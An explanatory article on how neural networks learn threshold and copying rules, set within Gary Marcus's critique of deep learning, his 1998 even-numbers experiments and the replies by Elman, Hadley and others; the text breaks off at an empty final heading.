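# Why neural-network classifiers can fail at simple threshold rules: Gary Marcus's critique of deep learning and common-sense inference

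## What is a threshold rule, and how does a neural network learn one?

A threshold rule gives an answer that depends only on whether a quantity is above or below a cut-off. Speed limits and pass marks are threshold rules. Someone who has heard the rule "say yes if the number is above 5" once can apply it to any number, including numbers that never came up when they learned it. An interval rule has two cut-offs, as in "over 10 and under 21".

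A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs agree with the answers supplied with the examples. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, is behind image recognition, speech recognition and the chatbots of the 2020s. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spent much of his career at New York University, is one of its best-known critics. He has argued since 1998 that such networks do not learn rules that hold for cases unlike their examples, and since 2018 that deep learning is the wrong tool for common-sense inference.

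Much of the dispute concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, wrote that deep networks are typically used for classification, with categories that can stand for words, places on a Go board or almost anything else. A threshold rule is about the smallest classification problem there is, with two categories and one number that decides between them. A classifier's errors on it therefore cannot be explained by unclear input, such as a blurred photograph or an ambiguous word.

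A common-sense inference is a conclusion people draw from everyday knowledge without having been taught the particular case. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US defence research agency DARPA, gives the example "can an elephant fit through the doorway?" People answer it using knowledge they rarely put into words, including how the physical world works, what motivates other people, and the facts an average adult knows. Threshold rules and common-sense inference appear in the same argument because both involve applying general rules or knowledge to a new case. The elephant question is itself a kind of threshold question, since it compares two sizes, but nobody supplies the numbers.

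### One unit

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Their ancestor is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s with a built-in threshold. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Michael Nielsen uses the example of deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Three facts each count as 1 if true and 0 if false: the weather is good, a partner wants to come, and the festival is near public transit. The perceptron multiplies each fact by a weight (6 for the weather, 2 for each of the others), adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold of 5. It therefore outputs 1 exactly when the weather is good, because the other two facts together reach only 4. With a threshold of 3, those two facts would be enough on their own.

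Modern units move the threshold to the other side of the inequality and call it the bias, b, which is the threshold with its sign reversed. A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through an activation function. Two common ones are the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. ReLU, max(0, z), is zero when z is negative and equals z otherwise. The perceptron's hard jump from 0 to 1 has almost disappeared from modern networks. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains that the slope of a hard step is zero almost everywhere, and training needs a nonzero slope.

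A sigmoid unit with one input x, a weight of 1 and a bias of −5 gives an output of 0.73 for x = 6, where the sum is 1, and 0.27 for x = 4, where the sum is −1. If any output of at least 0.5 counts as a yes, a convention Nielsen also uses, this unit computes the rule "yes if the number is at least 5". A larger weight makes the change more abrupt. With a weight of 10 and a bias of −50, the cut-off is still 5, but the output for 6 rises to 0.99995. In general the cut-off is at x = −b/w, as Nielsen shows in a later chapter of the textbook, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, where he raises the weight to 999 and gets a curve very close to a step.

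A pair of ReLU units can do the same thing. The difference max(0, x − 5) − max(0, x − 6) is 0 for every x up to 5, rises to 1 between 5 and 6, and stays at 1 for larger x.

### Layers, loss and gradient descent

Units stand in layers. Each unit in a layer takes as its inputs the outputs of the layer before, so a whole layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is now the list of inputs, each row of W holds the weights of one unit, and b lists the biases. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. One hidden layer with two units is enough for an interval rule. Give the units steep steps at 10 and at 21, and let the output unit add the first and subtract the second. The result is 1 between 10 and 21 and 0 everywhere else, a shape that Nielsen calls a bump. These are old ideas, but Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own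 Neural Network From Scratch*, point out that all of them are still at work in current frontier models.

A network begins with random weights, so its first answers are worthless. Training needs a measure of how wrong they are, and that measure is the loss. A simple version is the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) × Σ (yₙ − ŷₙ)²

Here N is the number of examples, yₙ is the right answer for example n (1 for yes, 0 for no) and ŷₙ is the network's output. Squared error is more useful for training than a count of wrong answers. As Nielsen explains, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight, whereas the squared error responds to every small change.

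Gradient descent uses that response. For each weight it works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weight rises, and moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Biases change in the same way, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently.

For a single sigmoid unit and a single example, the slope for the weight is 2(ŷ − y) × ŷ(1 − ŷ) × x, and the slope for the bias is the same without the x. If the weight and bias both start at 0, the unit outputs 0.5 for every number. The learning rate here is 0.1, and the first example is 7, with the answer yes. The slopes are −1.75 and −0.25, so the weight becomes 0.175 and the bias 0.025. The output for 7 rises to 0.78, but the output for 3 also rises, to 0.63. The second example is 3, with the answer no, and it lowers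 the weight to 0.087 and the bias to −0.004. The cut-off, −b/w, moves from −0.14 after the first step to 0.05 after the second, still far from 5. Many more rounds of the same two examples steepen the curve and move the cut-off between 3 and 7, so that the unit gets both answers right. The unit is never given the rule, and it learns a cut-off because having one reduces the loss.

To find out whether a network has learned more than its examples, researchers keep some examples back. The network adjusts its weights on the training examples only, and the score that counts is its accuracy on the test examples:

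accuracy = correct answers on test examples / number of test examples

Nielsen uses a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test images were written by different people. His network, a 74-line program, classifies more than 96 percent of the test digits correctly. The test is fair but fairly easy, because the new people write the same ten digits in much the same way. Marcus and his opponents disagree about how far test cases can differ from training cases before accuracy collapses.

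### Four threshold tasks

The experiments on this question use threshold rules in four main forms.

A threshold rule compares one number, x, with a fixed cut-off, c, and answers yes if x > c. A single unit represents this rule with a large weight w and a bias of −wc.

(b) The rule can also compare two numbers, with the output being yes if x₁ > x₂. Neither number has a fixed cut-off, since 3 is larger than 2 but smaller than 4. A single unit can still compute this rule. With weights w and −w, where w > 0, and no bias, its sum is w(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when the first number is larger.

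(c) The rule may depend on only one of a table's many columns. The answer is yes if column k exceeds c, whatever the other columns contain. For example, a table of loan applications might have forty columns, of which only income matters. One unit can also represent this rule by giving every other column a weight of zero, so that those columns don't affect the output. The network starts with random weights on all forty columns and has to learn from the examples which one matters.

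(d) For a signal, which is a series of samples over time, the answer is yes if any sample exceeds the cut-off c, that is, if max(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) > c. A temperature alarm on a cold store works like this.

No single unit can represent the signal task, even for signals with only two samples. Suppose the cut-off is 5, so the signals (6, 0) and (0, 6) should get a yes and (3, 3) should get a no. Because (3, 3) is halfway between the other two, its weighted sum is the average of theirs. If both of their sums are above the unit's own cut-off, the sum for (3, 3) is too, and the unit wrongly outputs a yes. A network with a hidden layer can represent the task if each sample has its own steep unit with a step at 5 and the output unit gives a yes when at least one of them is on.

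For all four tasks, then, one can write down suitable weights. Whether gradient descent finds them depends on the task and the examples.

### Inside and outside the examples

The training range is the span of numerical values in the training examples. If those values run from 0 to 100, then 40 is inside the range and 4,000 is outside it. Interpolation is answering for inputs between the training examples, such as 25 after training on 20 and 30. Extrapolation is answering for inputs outside the training range, such as 500 after training on nothing above 100.

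In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) treats each input as a list of yes-or-no features, such as animate or not animate. An input lies within what he calls the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new. If every training example is animate, for instance, any inanimate input lies outside the training space, whatever its other features.

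A number can be inside a network's training range but outside its training space, depending on how it is encoded as input. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book The Algebraic Mind, Marcus compares two models of how children predict which way a balance beam will tip. One model has a single input for the number of weights on a side, and three weights set it to 3.0. The other has a row of inputs, one for each possible number, and three weights switch on the third. A number can also be encoded as binary digits, with one input for each digit. Suppose a network trains on the even numbers from 0 to 14, each written as four binary digits. The number 7 is well inside the training range but outside the training space, because the last digit of every even number is 0 and the last digit of 7 is 1. Marcus's best-known experiment relies on this difference between range and space.

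Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training examples. If 1, 2 and 3 get a no and 7, 8 and 9 get a yes, a cut-off at 4 fits as well as a cut-off at 6. Marcus's 1998 paper has a less obvious case, in which the inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 are each paired with the same number as the answer. People expect 7 to give 7, but the rule "repeat even numbers, and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the examples equally well and gives 6. Every learner has an inductive bias, so a network that answers 6 has made no error of logic and simply has a different bias from ours.

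### The puzzle

A single sigmoid unit is a soft threshold, so a network can represent task (a), and the unqualified claim that neural networks cannot handle threshold rules is false. Nielsen explains a general theorem that also supports this. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. A threshold rule is not continuous because it jumps at the cut-off, but a steep enough continuous curve differs from it only in a narrow range around that point.

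Marcus knew the theorem in 1998 and did not dispute it, but he replied that such proofs concern what networks can represent and leave open what they can learn. Nielsen's proof shows how large this gap is. He divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, uses a pair of units to make a bump over each piece, and sets the height of each bump separately, which amounts to building a lookup table.

That recipe can produce the rule "say yes if the number is above 0.6" with five bumps, each a fifth wide, the first three set to −5 and the last two to +5. The network outputs 0.007 for numbers below the cut-off and 0.993 for numbers above it, so between 0 and 1 it gives the same answers as a single steep unit with its step at 0.6. For an input of 3, however, the single unit outputs a number very close to 1, while the five-bump network outputs exactly 0.5, which is neither yes nor no. Every bump has ended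 before 3, so the two units of each pair cancel and the sum is 0.

Both networks fit every example between 0 and 1, but only one has the rule a person would infer from those examples. If real networks fail at thresholds, the explanation probably lies in which of the many fitting solutions gradient descent finds and how far the test numbers are from the training numbers.

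## What did Marcus argue, and which examples did he give?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights and biases on roughly a million photographs. Its results on ImageNet, a challenge in sorting images into about a thousand categories, helped make deep learning the best-known technique in AI. Expectations rose quickly, and in 2016 Andrew Ng, who led AI groups at Google and Baidu, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, either now or in the near future. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which Marcus published in January 2018, is in part a reply to claims like Ng's. Marcus argued that machines could not do many of the things people do in a second, and his common-sense examples are questions that people can answer that quickly.

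Marcus spreads his central argument over several parts of the paper. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Deep learning, as most people use it, is a statistical technique that fits a mapping from inputs to outputs, for example from photographs to labels.
2. Such a mapping works well when examples are plentiful and the test cases closely resemble them, because the network can then interpolate.
3. Common-sense questions meet neither condition. Nobody has a large set of worked examples for them, and a new question may be unlike any earlier one.
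4. Common-sense questions therefore call for other kinds of tools, to be used beside deep learning.

Marcus accepts that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique, so his argument is about learning from limited data. Later in 2018 Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, objected that nobody had proved any limit on deep learning. Marcus conceded this in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), but replied that the observed failures were still strong evidence of some limit.

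### Mappings, representations and labels

Dietterich had already attacked step 1 in tweets in January. He wrote that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", as quoted in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). His example was machine translation, in which a network reads the source sentence, holds a representation of it in memory and uses that to generate the translation. He said this worked better than anything from "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, the older style of programming with explicit symbols and rules. In his opening tweet, which The Next Web reprinted in *That’s not how any of this works* (2018), he also complained that Marcus barely mentioned translation and belittled ImageNet by calling its world "very finite".

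Marcus and Dietterich were closer on representations than their exchange suggests. Marcus describes how hidden units come to respond to horizontal lines, or to larger parts of a picture, without anyone designing them to. He doubts whether networks also form variables, which are placeholders that any item can fill. Translation is the stronger half of Dietterich's objection, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited and a translation program constantly has to handle new ones. Step 2 of Marcus's argument depends on why translating new sentences counts as staying close to the training examples, which he does not explain in any detail.

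Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, backed Dietterich. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answers, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero", as Synced reported. The text doesn't support the charge of confusion, because Marcus discusses networks that train without labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, and calls the approach useful. He doubts that it solves the problem, because the resulting system would still need enormous amounts of data and have no explicit variables.

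LeCun's complaint does point to a weakness in the argument, however. Step 3 assumes that a network can learn to answer common-sense questions only from examples of such questions, but a network trained on some other task might pick up the knowledge along the way. The language models of the 2020s begin their training much like the video networks, by predicting the next piece of a text, so whether the argument applies to them depends largely on that assumption.

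### The schmister

Marcus supports the argument with ten concerns about deep learning: it needs a great deal of data; it learns shallowly and transfers poorly to altered tasks; it has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence; it struggles with open-ended inference; outsiders cannot easily see how it reaches an answer; it makes little use of prior knowledge; it does not by itself separate causes from correlations; it presumes a stable world; its answers are good approximations but cannot be fully trusted; and it is hard to engineer with. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, noted this cautious phrasing and placed the paper in a recurring pattern in which AI's early successes draw philosophical criticism about every thirty years, with previous rounds around 1958 and 1988.

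Marcus introduces his concern about data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister who is over 10 and under 21. Anyone who hears this definition, perhaps with a single example, can work out whether they or their best friend have a schmister, and that their parents probably don't.

The age condition is an interval rule. The rest of the definition has nothing to do with a number. Written out in full, x is a schmister of y if

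x is a sister of y, and 10 < age(x) < 21

Here x and y are variables that can stand for any two people without changing the rule. Marcus says people have "a capacity to represent abstract relationships between algebra-like variables", which he thinks deep learning lacks.

To apply the definition, a person has to know what a sister is and roughly how old the sister in question is. The inference about parents also requires knowing that large age gaps between siblings are rare. A father of 45, for example, has a schmister only if one of his sisters is more than 24 years younger than he is. The definition mentions neither parents nor age gaps, so people must get this knowledge elsewhere.

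A classifier would learn the same concept from a list of cases. Suppose the list contains sisters aged 8, 14, 17 and 26, with the answers no, yes, yes and no. These cases fit any lower cut-off between 8 and 14 and any upper cut-off between 17 and 26, so they don't determine the answer for a sister aged 12 or 20. With ages in whole years, the list would need cases at 10, 11, 20 and 21 to specify the rule as precisely as a one-sentence definition does.

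The schmister comparison is uneven, because the person is given the rule and the network gets only examples. Marcus acknowledges this, and part of his complaint is that deep learning in 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. But he also argues that people need few examples even when nobody states the rule. He cites a 1999 experiment, which he published with three colleagues, in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from a small number of unlabelled examples within two minutes. This supports his claim about data better than the schmister example does, because the infants, like a network, had only examples to learn from, although the rules they learned did not involve cut-offs in a quantity.

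Some of the Reddit users whose reactions Synced collected objected that Marcus had overlooked zero-shot and few-shot methods, which aim to handle a new category after seeing no labelled examples of it, or only a few. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (Wolff, 2018), which appeared in the same month as Marcus's paper, instead accepted his concern. In it, J. Gerard Wolff, a British researcher with a background in cognitive psychology, promotes his own SP system, a computer model that stores knowledge as patterns and learns by compressing information. He argues that the system can learn from a single experience, like a child who sees one dog and then points out others. He cites his earlier publications as support but does not compare the system with a neural network on the same task. Even if the system fully succeeded at this kind of learning, it would not explain how people understand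 "schmister", because generalising from one dog is different from applying a definition.

Marcus's 2018 paper has no example of signal thresholding, such as the temperature alarm, and the schmister is his nearest case. The paper does compare two numbers in a passage on what ordinary computer programs do well, where the rule is "if x is greater than y, perform some action." A program containing this line handles any values of x and y, including ones nobody has tried before. Marcus used almost the same line in the Nautilus essay. Both the comparison and the schmister are illustrations, and he reports no experiments on either in these pieces. The network experiment of his own that he describes most fully dates from 1997, when networks learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones.

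### Three everyday questions

Marcus uses "open-ended inference" to mean inference that goes beyond what a text states. The reading programs of 2017 had some success on SQuAD, a test in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. They did far worse when they had to combine several sentences or add background knowledge. A reader who misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom, or what will probably happen next.

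These systems had little background knowledge partly because researchers usually gave a network a set of examples and left it to learn everything from them. Marcus mentions a 2016 project on falling block towers in which the network learned from pixels alone, although physicists have known the relevant laws since Newton. He blames this on a culture of contests on prepared data sets, such as those on the website Kaggle, and writes that "life is not a Kaggle competition". He adds that no one can learn from a training set how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

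His three best-known questions appear in the paper's discussion of prior knowledge. They come from *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015), a review he wrote with the computer scientist Ernie Davis. The review opens with the questions of who is taller, Prince William or his baby son Prince George; whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt; and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin.

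Like the question about the elephant and the doorway, the one about the princes compares two sizes without giving either. People can answer it because they know that a father is an adult and that adults are much taller than babies. The rule "fathers are taller than their sons" also works here, but it fails for many grown sons. Davis and Marcus also run the inference backwards. Someone who sees a six-foot person holding a two-foot person, and is told that they are father and son, doesn't need to ask which is which.

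Answering whether a salad can be made from a polyester shirt requires knowing that salads are for eating and that people do not eat polyester. These facts are so obvious that people rarely have a reason to write them down. The answer does not depend on a quantity, and knowledge of knives and fabrics does not rule the shirt out, since a cook could cut it into strips as easily as a lettuce.

The carrot example requires knowing that a pin is hard and sharp, that a carrot is softer, and that the softer thing gives way. Davis and Marcus point out that a reasoning program would be unlikely to have a stored fact about pins and carrots. It would need a general rule about pushing sharp objects into other objects, but it is hard to decide how general to make that rule. The same rule might cover a nail in wood, a staple in paper and a spade in the ground. A finger pushed through a knitted mitten is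 less clear, and a pin dipped into water makes a hole that fills at once. They wrote that nobody had a general solution for choosing the right breadth. A learner faces the same difficulty when several rules fit its examples, and here the examples also come without a list of the features that count.

Davis and Marcus gave a further reason to expect trouble for any method that relies on large collections of text. A few cases appear constantly and a vast number almost never, a pattern researchers call a long tail. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts mention this. Davis and Marcus conjectured that common-sense knowledge is full of such facts, so a system makes quick progress on the common cases and then stalls. This is the best support for step 3, because it explains why the examples should be scarce even in a very large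 collection. How serious this scarcity is depends on the size of the collection and on how well a network can apply what it learned from the common cases to the rare ones.

The review is less kind to step 4. By 2015 programmers had well-understood methods for some kinds of common-sense reasoning, and comparison was among them. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, a program can infer that he died first. Writing b for the year of birth and d for the year of death, with M for Mozart and B for Beethoven, the two facts are

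b_M < b_B

d_M − b_M < d_B − b_B

and adding them gives d_M < d_B. Davis and Marcus call reasoning about times and durations largely solved, and say that it nearly always reduces to small sets of inequalities like these. The hard part was getting the inequalities out of ordinary language, because writers often leave the order of events for the reader to infer.

Rule-based AI had no general solution to common-sense inference either. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, was meant to take ten years and was still running three decades later. Its public version held about two million facts in 2012, mostly about which things belong to which categories, and Davis and Marcus found no systematic evaluation of what it could do. They doubted that any single method would be enough. Deep learning's failure to answer common-sense questions is therefore a reason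 to look at other tools, but a much weaker reason to expect them to succeed.

Wolff was more hopeful about his own tool, the SP system, and saw considerable potential in it for the kinds of reasoning that Davis and Marcus discuss. He listed several forms of inference that it could already do, including chains of reasoning and reasoning with default values, but admitted that nobody had yet explored whether it could do open-ended inference.

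### Answers that cannot be fully trusted

Step 2 requires test cases that resemble the training examples, and Marcus's ninth concern is relevant to how close that resemblance must be. He lists image classifiers that mistook yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator, and lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs. People do not make these mistakes, and they still see the altered signs as signs.

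The reading programs were as easy to mislead. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen of them by inserting irrelevant sentences into the passages. In one passage, John Elway was the winning quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the inserted sentence gave the jersey number of a fictional quarterback, Jeff Dean, in a fictional "Champ Bowl". The programs' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. This is stronger evidence for Marcus than the carrot or shirt examples, because Jia and Liang measured a failure in many systems, whereas by his own account nobody had yet tried his three questions on a deep network. Their result applies to the reading programs of 2017 and doesn't show whether a different network, or the same one with more varied training, would have answered correctly.

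Wolff thought his system was unlikely to make such bizarre errors. He reported that it could recognise words with missing, added or wrong letters, but he had not tested whether it would mistake an abstract pattern for an ordinary object.

### One tool among many

Near the end of the 2018 paper, Marcus writes that he does not propose abandoning deep learning. He compares it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers, wrenches and pliers. He calls it a valuable tool for classifying images and sounds when there is plenty of data. For reasoning, he wants to combine it with symbolic programs in a hybrid system.

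Some readers took Marcus to mean something harsher. The Next Web wrote that he thought the research community should give up on deep learning and start over. Marcus had encouraged this reading in a September 2017 tweet, reproduced in the article, where he wrote that deep learning was not enough and that "we need to start over". In December 2018 he protested in the Nautilus essay that LeCun had wrongly accused him of hating deep learning. He wrote that he had used it at his own company and objected to its advocates overselling it.

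In October 2026, when OpenAI published a broad set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model, Marcus was still asking how far a network's abilities extend beyond its training. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. Without that information, he argued, nobody could tell whether the system was a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of artificial training data and automatic proof checking that would not work outside mathematics.

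## Why did Marcus's networks fail to copy odd numbers?

Copying, or f(x) = x, is as easy to state as a threshold rule but in one respect harder to learn. A threshold rule has only two answers, and a learner normally sees both in training. Copying has a different right answer for every input, so a learner that has never seen 15 has also never had to produce it. Marcus chose copying for his 1998 experiments because remembering old cases doesn't give the answer to a new one. Language has many rules of this kind. In *Relations between Variables* he mentions adding -ing to a verb stem, which English speakers can do with any verb, even one as odd as "outgorbachev".

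### The even-numbers experiment

Marcus wrote each number as a string of ten binary digits. His network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with ten hidden units between them. After training on all 1,024 possible strings, the network copied them correctly. When he trained it only on even numbers, it failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s followed by a 0. It still failed to copy odd numbers when he changed the learning rate or the order of the examples, or added hidden units or layers.

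In *Relations between Variables*, the network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that end in 0. When it is then given 1111, it generally answers 1110, so f(15) = 14. Networks of this type can copy even numbers that were missing from their training examples, so the network has not simply memorised a list. The adults Marcus informally surveyed all expected 1111 to give 1111.

### From 1111 to 1110

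The networks failed because of how training changes the weights, which can be shown with just the output unit for the last digit and no hidden layer. In this example, all four weights start at 0.1 and the bias at 0. The first training example is 14, or 1110. The weighted sum is 0.3 and the output is 0.57, but the right answer is 0. The slope for each weight comes from the formula used earlier for 7 and 3, which has the input x as a factor. The first three inputs are 1, so their slopes are 0.28, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers their weights to 0.072 and the bias to −0.028. The last input is 0, so its slope is 0 and its weight stays at 0.1.

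The other even numbers have the same effect. The correct last digit is always 0, so training keeps lowering the bias and the first three weights until the output is close to 0 for every example. Suppose training stops with those weights at −1 and the bias at −3. For the input 1111, the sum is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 − 3 = −5.9, and the output is 0.003. The output would round to 1 only if the last weight were above 6, but it is still 0.1. The other three output units have learned to copy their own digits, and the last input adds only its small starting weight to their sums, so they are still correct and the network outputs 1110.

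The networks failed for two reasons. An input that is always 0 leaves its outgoing weights unchanged, whatever the rest of the network learns, which Marcus calls input independence. Training also adjusts the weights into each output unit using that unit's own error, so three units learning to copy has no effect on the fourth. He calls this output independence, and the two together training independence.

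Adding a hidden layer helps little. The slopes for the weights from the last input to the hidden units also contain x, which is 0 in every training example, so these weights stay at their starting values too. Marcus grants that the output units influence one another a little because they share the hidden units. But each output unit still has to learn separately how to use the hidden units' activity, and the correct answer for the last one was always 0 in training. More hidden units or layers provide more combinations of the digits, but these don't make the last output learn to copy its digit as the other outputs do. Marcus suggests thinking of such a network as a set of independent classifiers, one for each output.

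Writing the digits as −1 and 1 makes the last input nonzero, so its weight does change. But that input never varies in training, so it works like a second bias, and Marcus found that the network still learned only to give the same answer every time.

### Thresholds and the choice of input code

A unit can learn a threshold rule correctly despite the same gap in training. Suppose a single unit learns "above 5" from the even numbers 0 to 14, again written as four binary digits, with starting weights close to 0. The first three digits are enough to separate 0, 2 and 4 from the rest. Each odd number differs from the even number just below it only in the last digit, whose weight is still close to 0, so the unit gives both the same answer. It treats 5 like 4 and 7 like 6, and gets all eight odd numbers right. If the rule is "above 6", it gets 7 wrong, because it still gives 7 the same answer as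 6, which is now "no". So training independence causes errors on a threshold rule only where the correct answer depends on the untrained input.

With some codes, test numbers routinely activate inputs that were never active in training. If each number has its own input and training covers 1 to 10, the input for 12 has never been active, so the answer for 12 depends on a random starting weight and the bias. A signal can have the same problem if it has a peak at a position where no training signal had one.

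The obvious remedy is to enter the number as a single value. Marcus considered this in 1998 and agreed that it works for copying, since one input joined to one output by a weight of 1 copies any number. He did not count it as a counterexample because, in his view, the input unit is then a variable and the connection is a copy instruction, so the network carries out the symbolic operation that his opponents hoped to do without. According to *Relations between Variables*, such a network can also learn only functions of the form f(x) = mx + b, so it could not learn to predict a person's telephone number from their place in the phone book.

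This answer suits Marcus's debate about whether the mind uses variables. It matters less to someone who wants a working classifier and can choose the input code. For that person, the experiment has the narrower lesson that the failure comes from the learning rule and the input code together, and that a different code can remove it. If the code represents each number as a single quantity, the network has a different difficulty, with numbers beyond the training range.

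### Elman's reply

Marcus also tested the simple recurrent network, which the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman designed to read a sentence word by word and predict each next word. An extra layer holds a copy of the hidden layer's previous state, so earlier words can affect the prediction. Marcus trained the network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People finish the sentence with "blicket". Depending on its random starting weights, the network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes made no strong prediction. Each word had its own output unit, and the target for the "blicket" unit had been 0 throughout training.

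Elman's 1998 reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, distinguishes two meanings of "outside the training space." One is a familiar item in an unfamiliar role, such as a noun that has appeared only as a subject and now appears as an object. The other is an input made of features the learner has never met. Marcus meant the second, and Elman thought it appropriate for a network to fail there. Similarly, cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to them, and people cannot see infrared light. Elman added that infants bring a great deal of earlier experience to a laboratory, whereas a network's experience is usually limited to the simulation.

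The comparison with the cats is weak for the odd numbers, because anyone who can read has already seen a 1 in the last place. The point about experience is stronger, and Marcus had tried to address it. He first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then trained it on even numbers to reverse the string, so that 11001 becomes 10011. It did not reverse odd numbers properly, even though the last digit had been active in the first task. In a later experiment, a network learned to invert all sixteen four-digit strings, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and was then trained to copy using only those that ended in 0. It failed to copy 1111. Experience with a digit in one task did not carry over to another. However, each network had only one earlier task, while a person has had thousands in which it helped to treat all the columns alike. Researchers in meta-learning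 study whether training on very many tasks can teach a network to do the same.

Elman's own simulation tested familiar words in new roles. He trained a network on sentences from a small artificial language in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training trials it did, because "boy" had occurred in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the hidden layer had come to represent these words similarly. The prediction faded with much more training on the same sentences.

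Marcus had seen the same fading. He trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill loved both Mary and Susan, and it predicted "Mary" and "Susan" about equally after "John blickets". After he trained it on "John blickets Susan", its prediction of "Mary" fell, though a person would not find "John blickets Mary" any less grammatical after hearing the other sentence. Elman considers the fading sensible, because a word that never appears where one would expect it may be ungrammatical there, as "disappeared" is in "she disappeared the ice". Both accounts are reasonable for grammar, but neither helps with copying. As Marcus replied in *Relations between Variables*, Elman's network only had to put "boy" into a category it had already learned, whereas a copier has to produce something new.

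The computer scientist Robert Hadley raised a different objection in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* (2001). He pointed out that "blicket" is made of letters and sounds that English speakers have met many times. If the network received those sounds instead of one unit per word, nothing about "blicket" would lie outside its training space. Marcus answered that overlapping codes create confusion when a network represents several possible next words at once. If four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, then activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two.

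Hadley still accepted Marcus's conclusion, but for a different reason. People complete "Blicket biffle biffle" correctly within seconds of hearing "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and one more example. He argued that connections in the brain do not change fast enough for this to be training, so people must be using skills they already have. If he is right, a person who copies 1111 and a network that has just started to learn are not doing the same task, and the comparison between them is less direct than it looks.

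### Seven-month-olds

Infants have fewer skills to fall back on, which is why Marcus's 1999 study of seven-month-olds caused so much argument. The infants first listened to three-word "sentences" from an artificial language. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB. They then heard test sentences made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", each from a speaker with a flashing light. They looked longer at the light when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard. In two of the experiments, Marcus and his colleagues chose the sounds so that the infants could not rely on features such as voicing, the difference between "b" and "p". Marcus gave Elman's network the same task, and it could not predict how the new sentences would end.

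The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut objected to the conclusion that infants learn algebra-like rules. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) notes that both sides agreed that a network generalises only where its patterns of activity overlap. But McClelland and Plaut argued that this overlap could arise inside the network, from earlier learning, rather than in the raw sounds. Perhaps the syllables differed in loudness, so that a familiar pattern was also a familiar sequence of loud and soft. Or perhaps infants register whether each syllable repeats the one before. Then AAB becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", and ordinary statistical learning can tell them apart.

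A better-controlled experiment could settle the question of loudness. The suggestion about repetition is more serious, because it shows that the infants' behaviour alone cannot settle whether they learned a rule. But it also raises the question of how infants detect repetition. An infant who notices that "wo" has come twice, the first time it comes up that day, already has a way of detecting sameness that works for any syllable. Asking where that ability comes from is close to what Marcus was asking about copying.

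At least nine models of the infant results appeared in less than a year. Marcus did not deny that a network could reproduce the results, but he asked whether the successful models contained variables under another name. Alhama and Zuidema (2018) reviewed the dispute in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training* and found that it had centred mostly on variants of Elman's network. In the paper's subtitle, they ask what a network needs in order to learn "truly general identity rules".

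### Same or different

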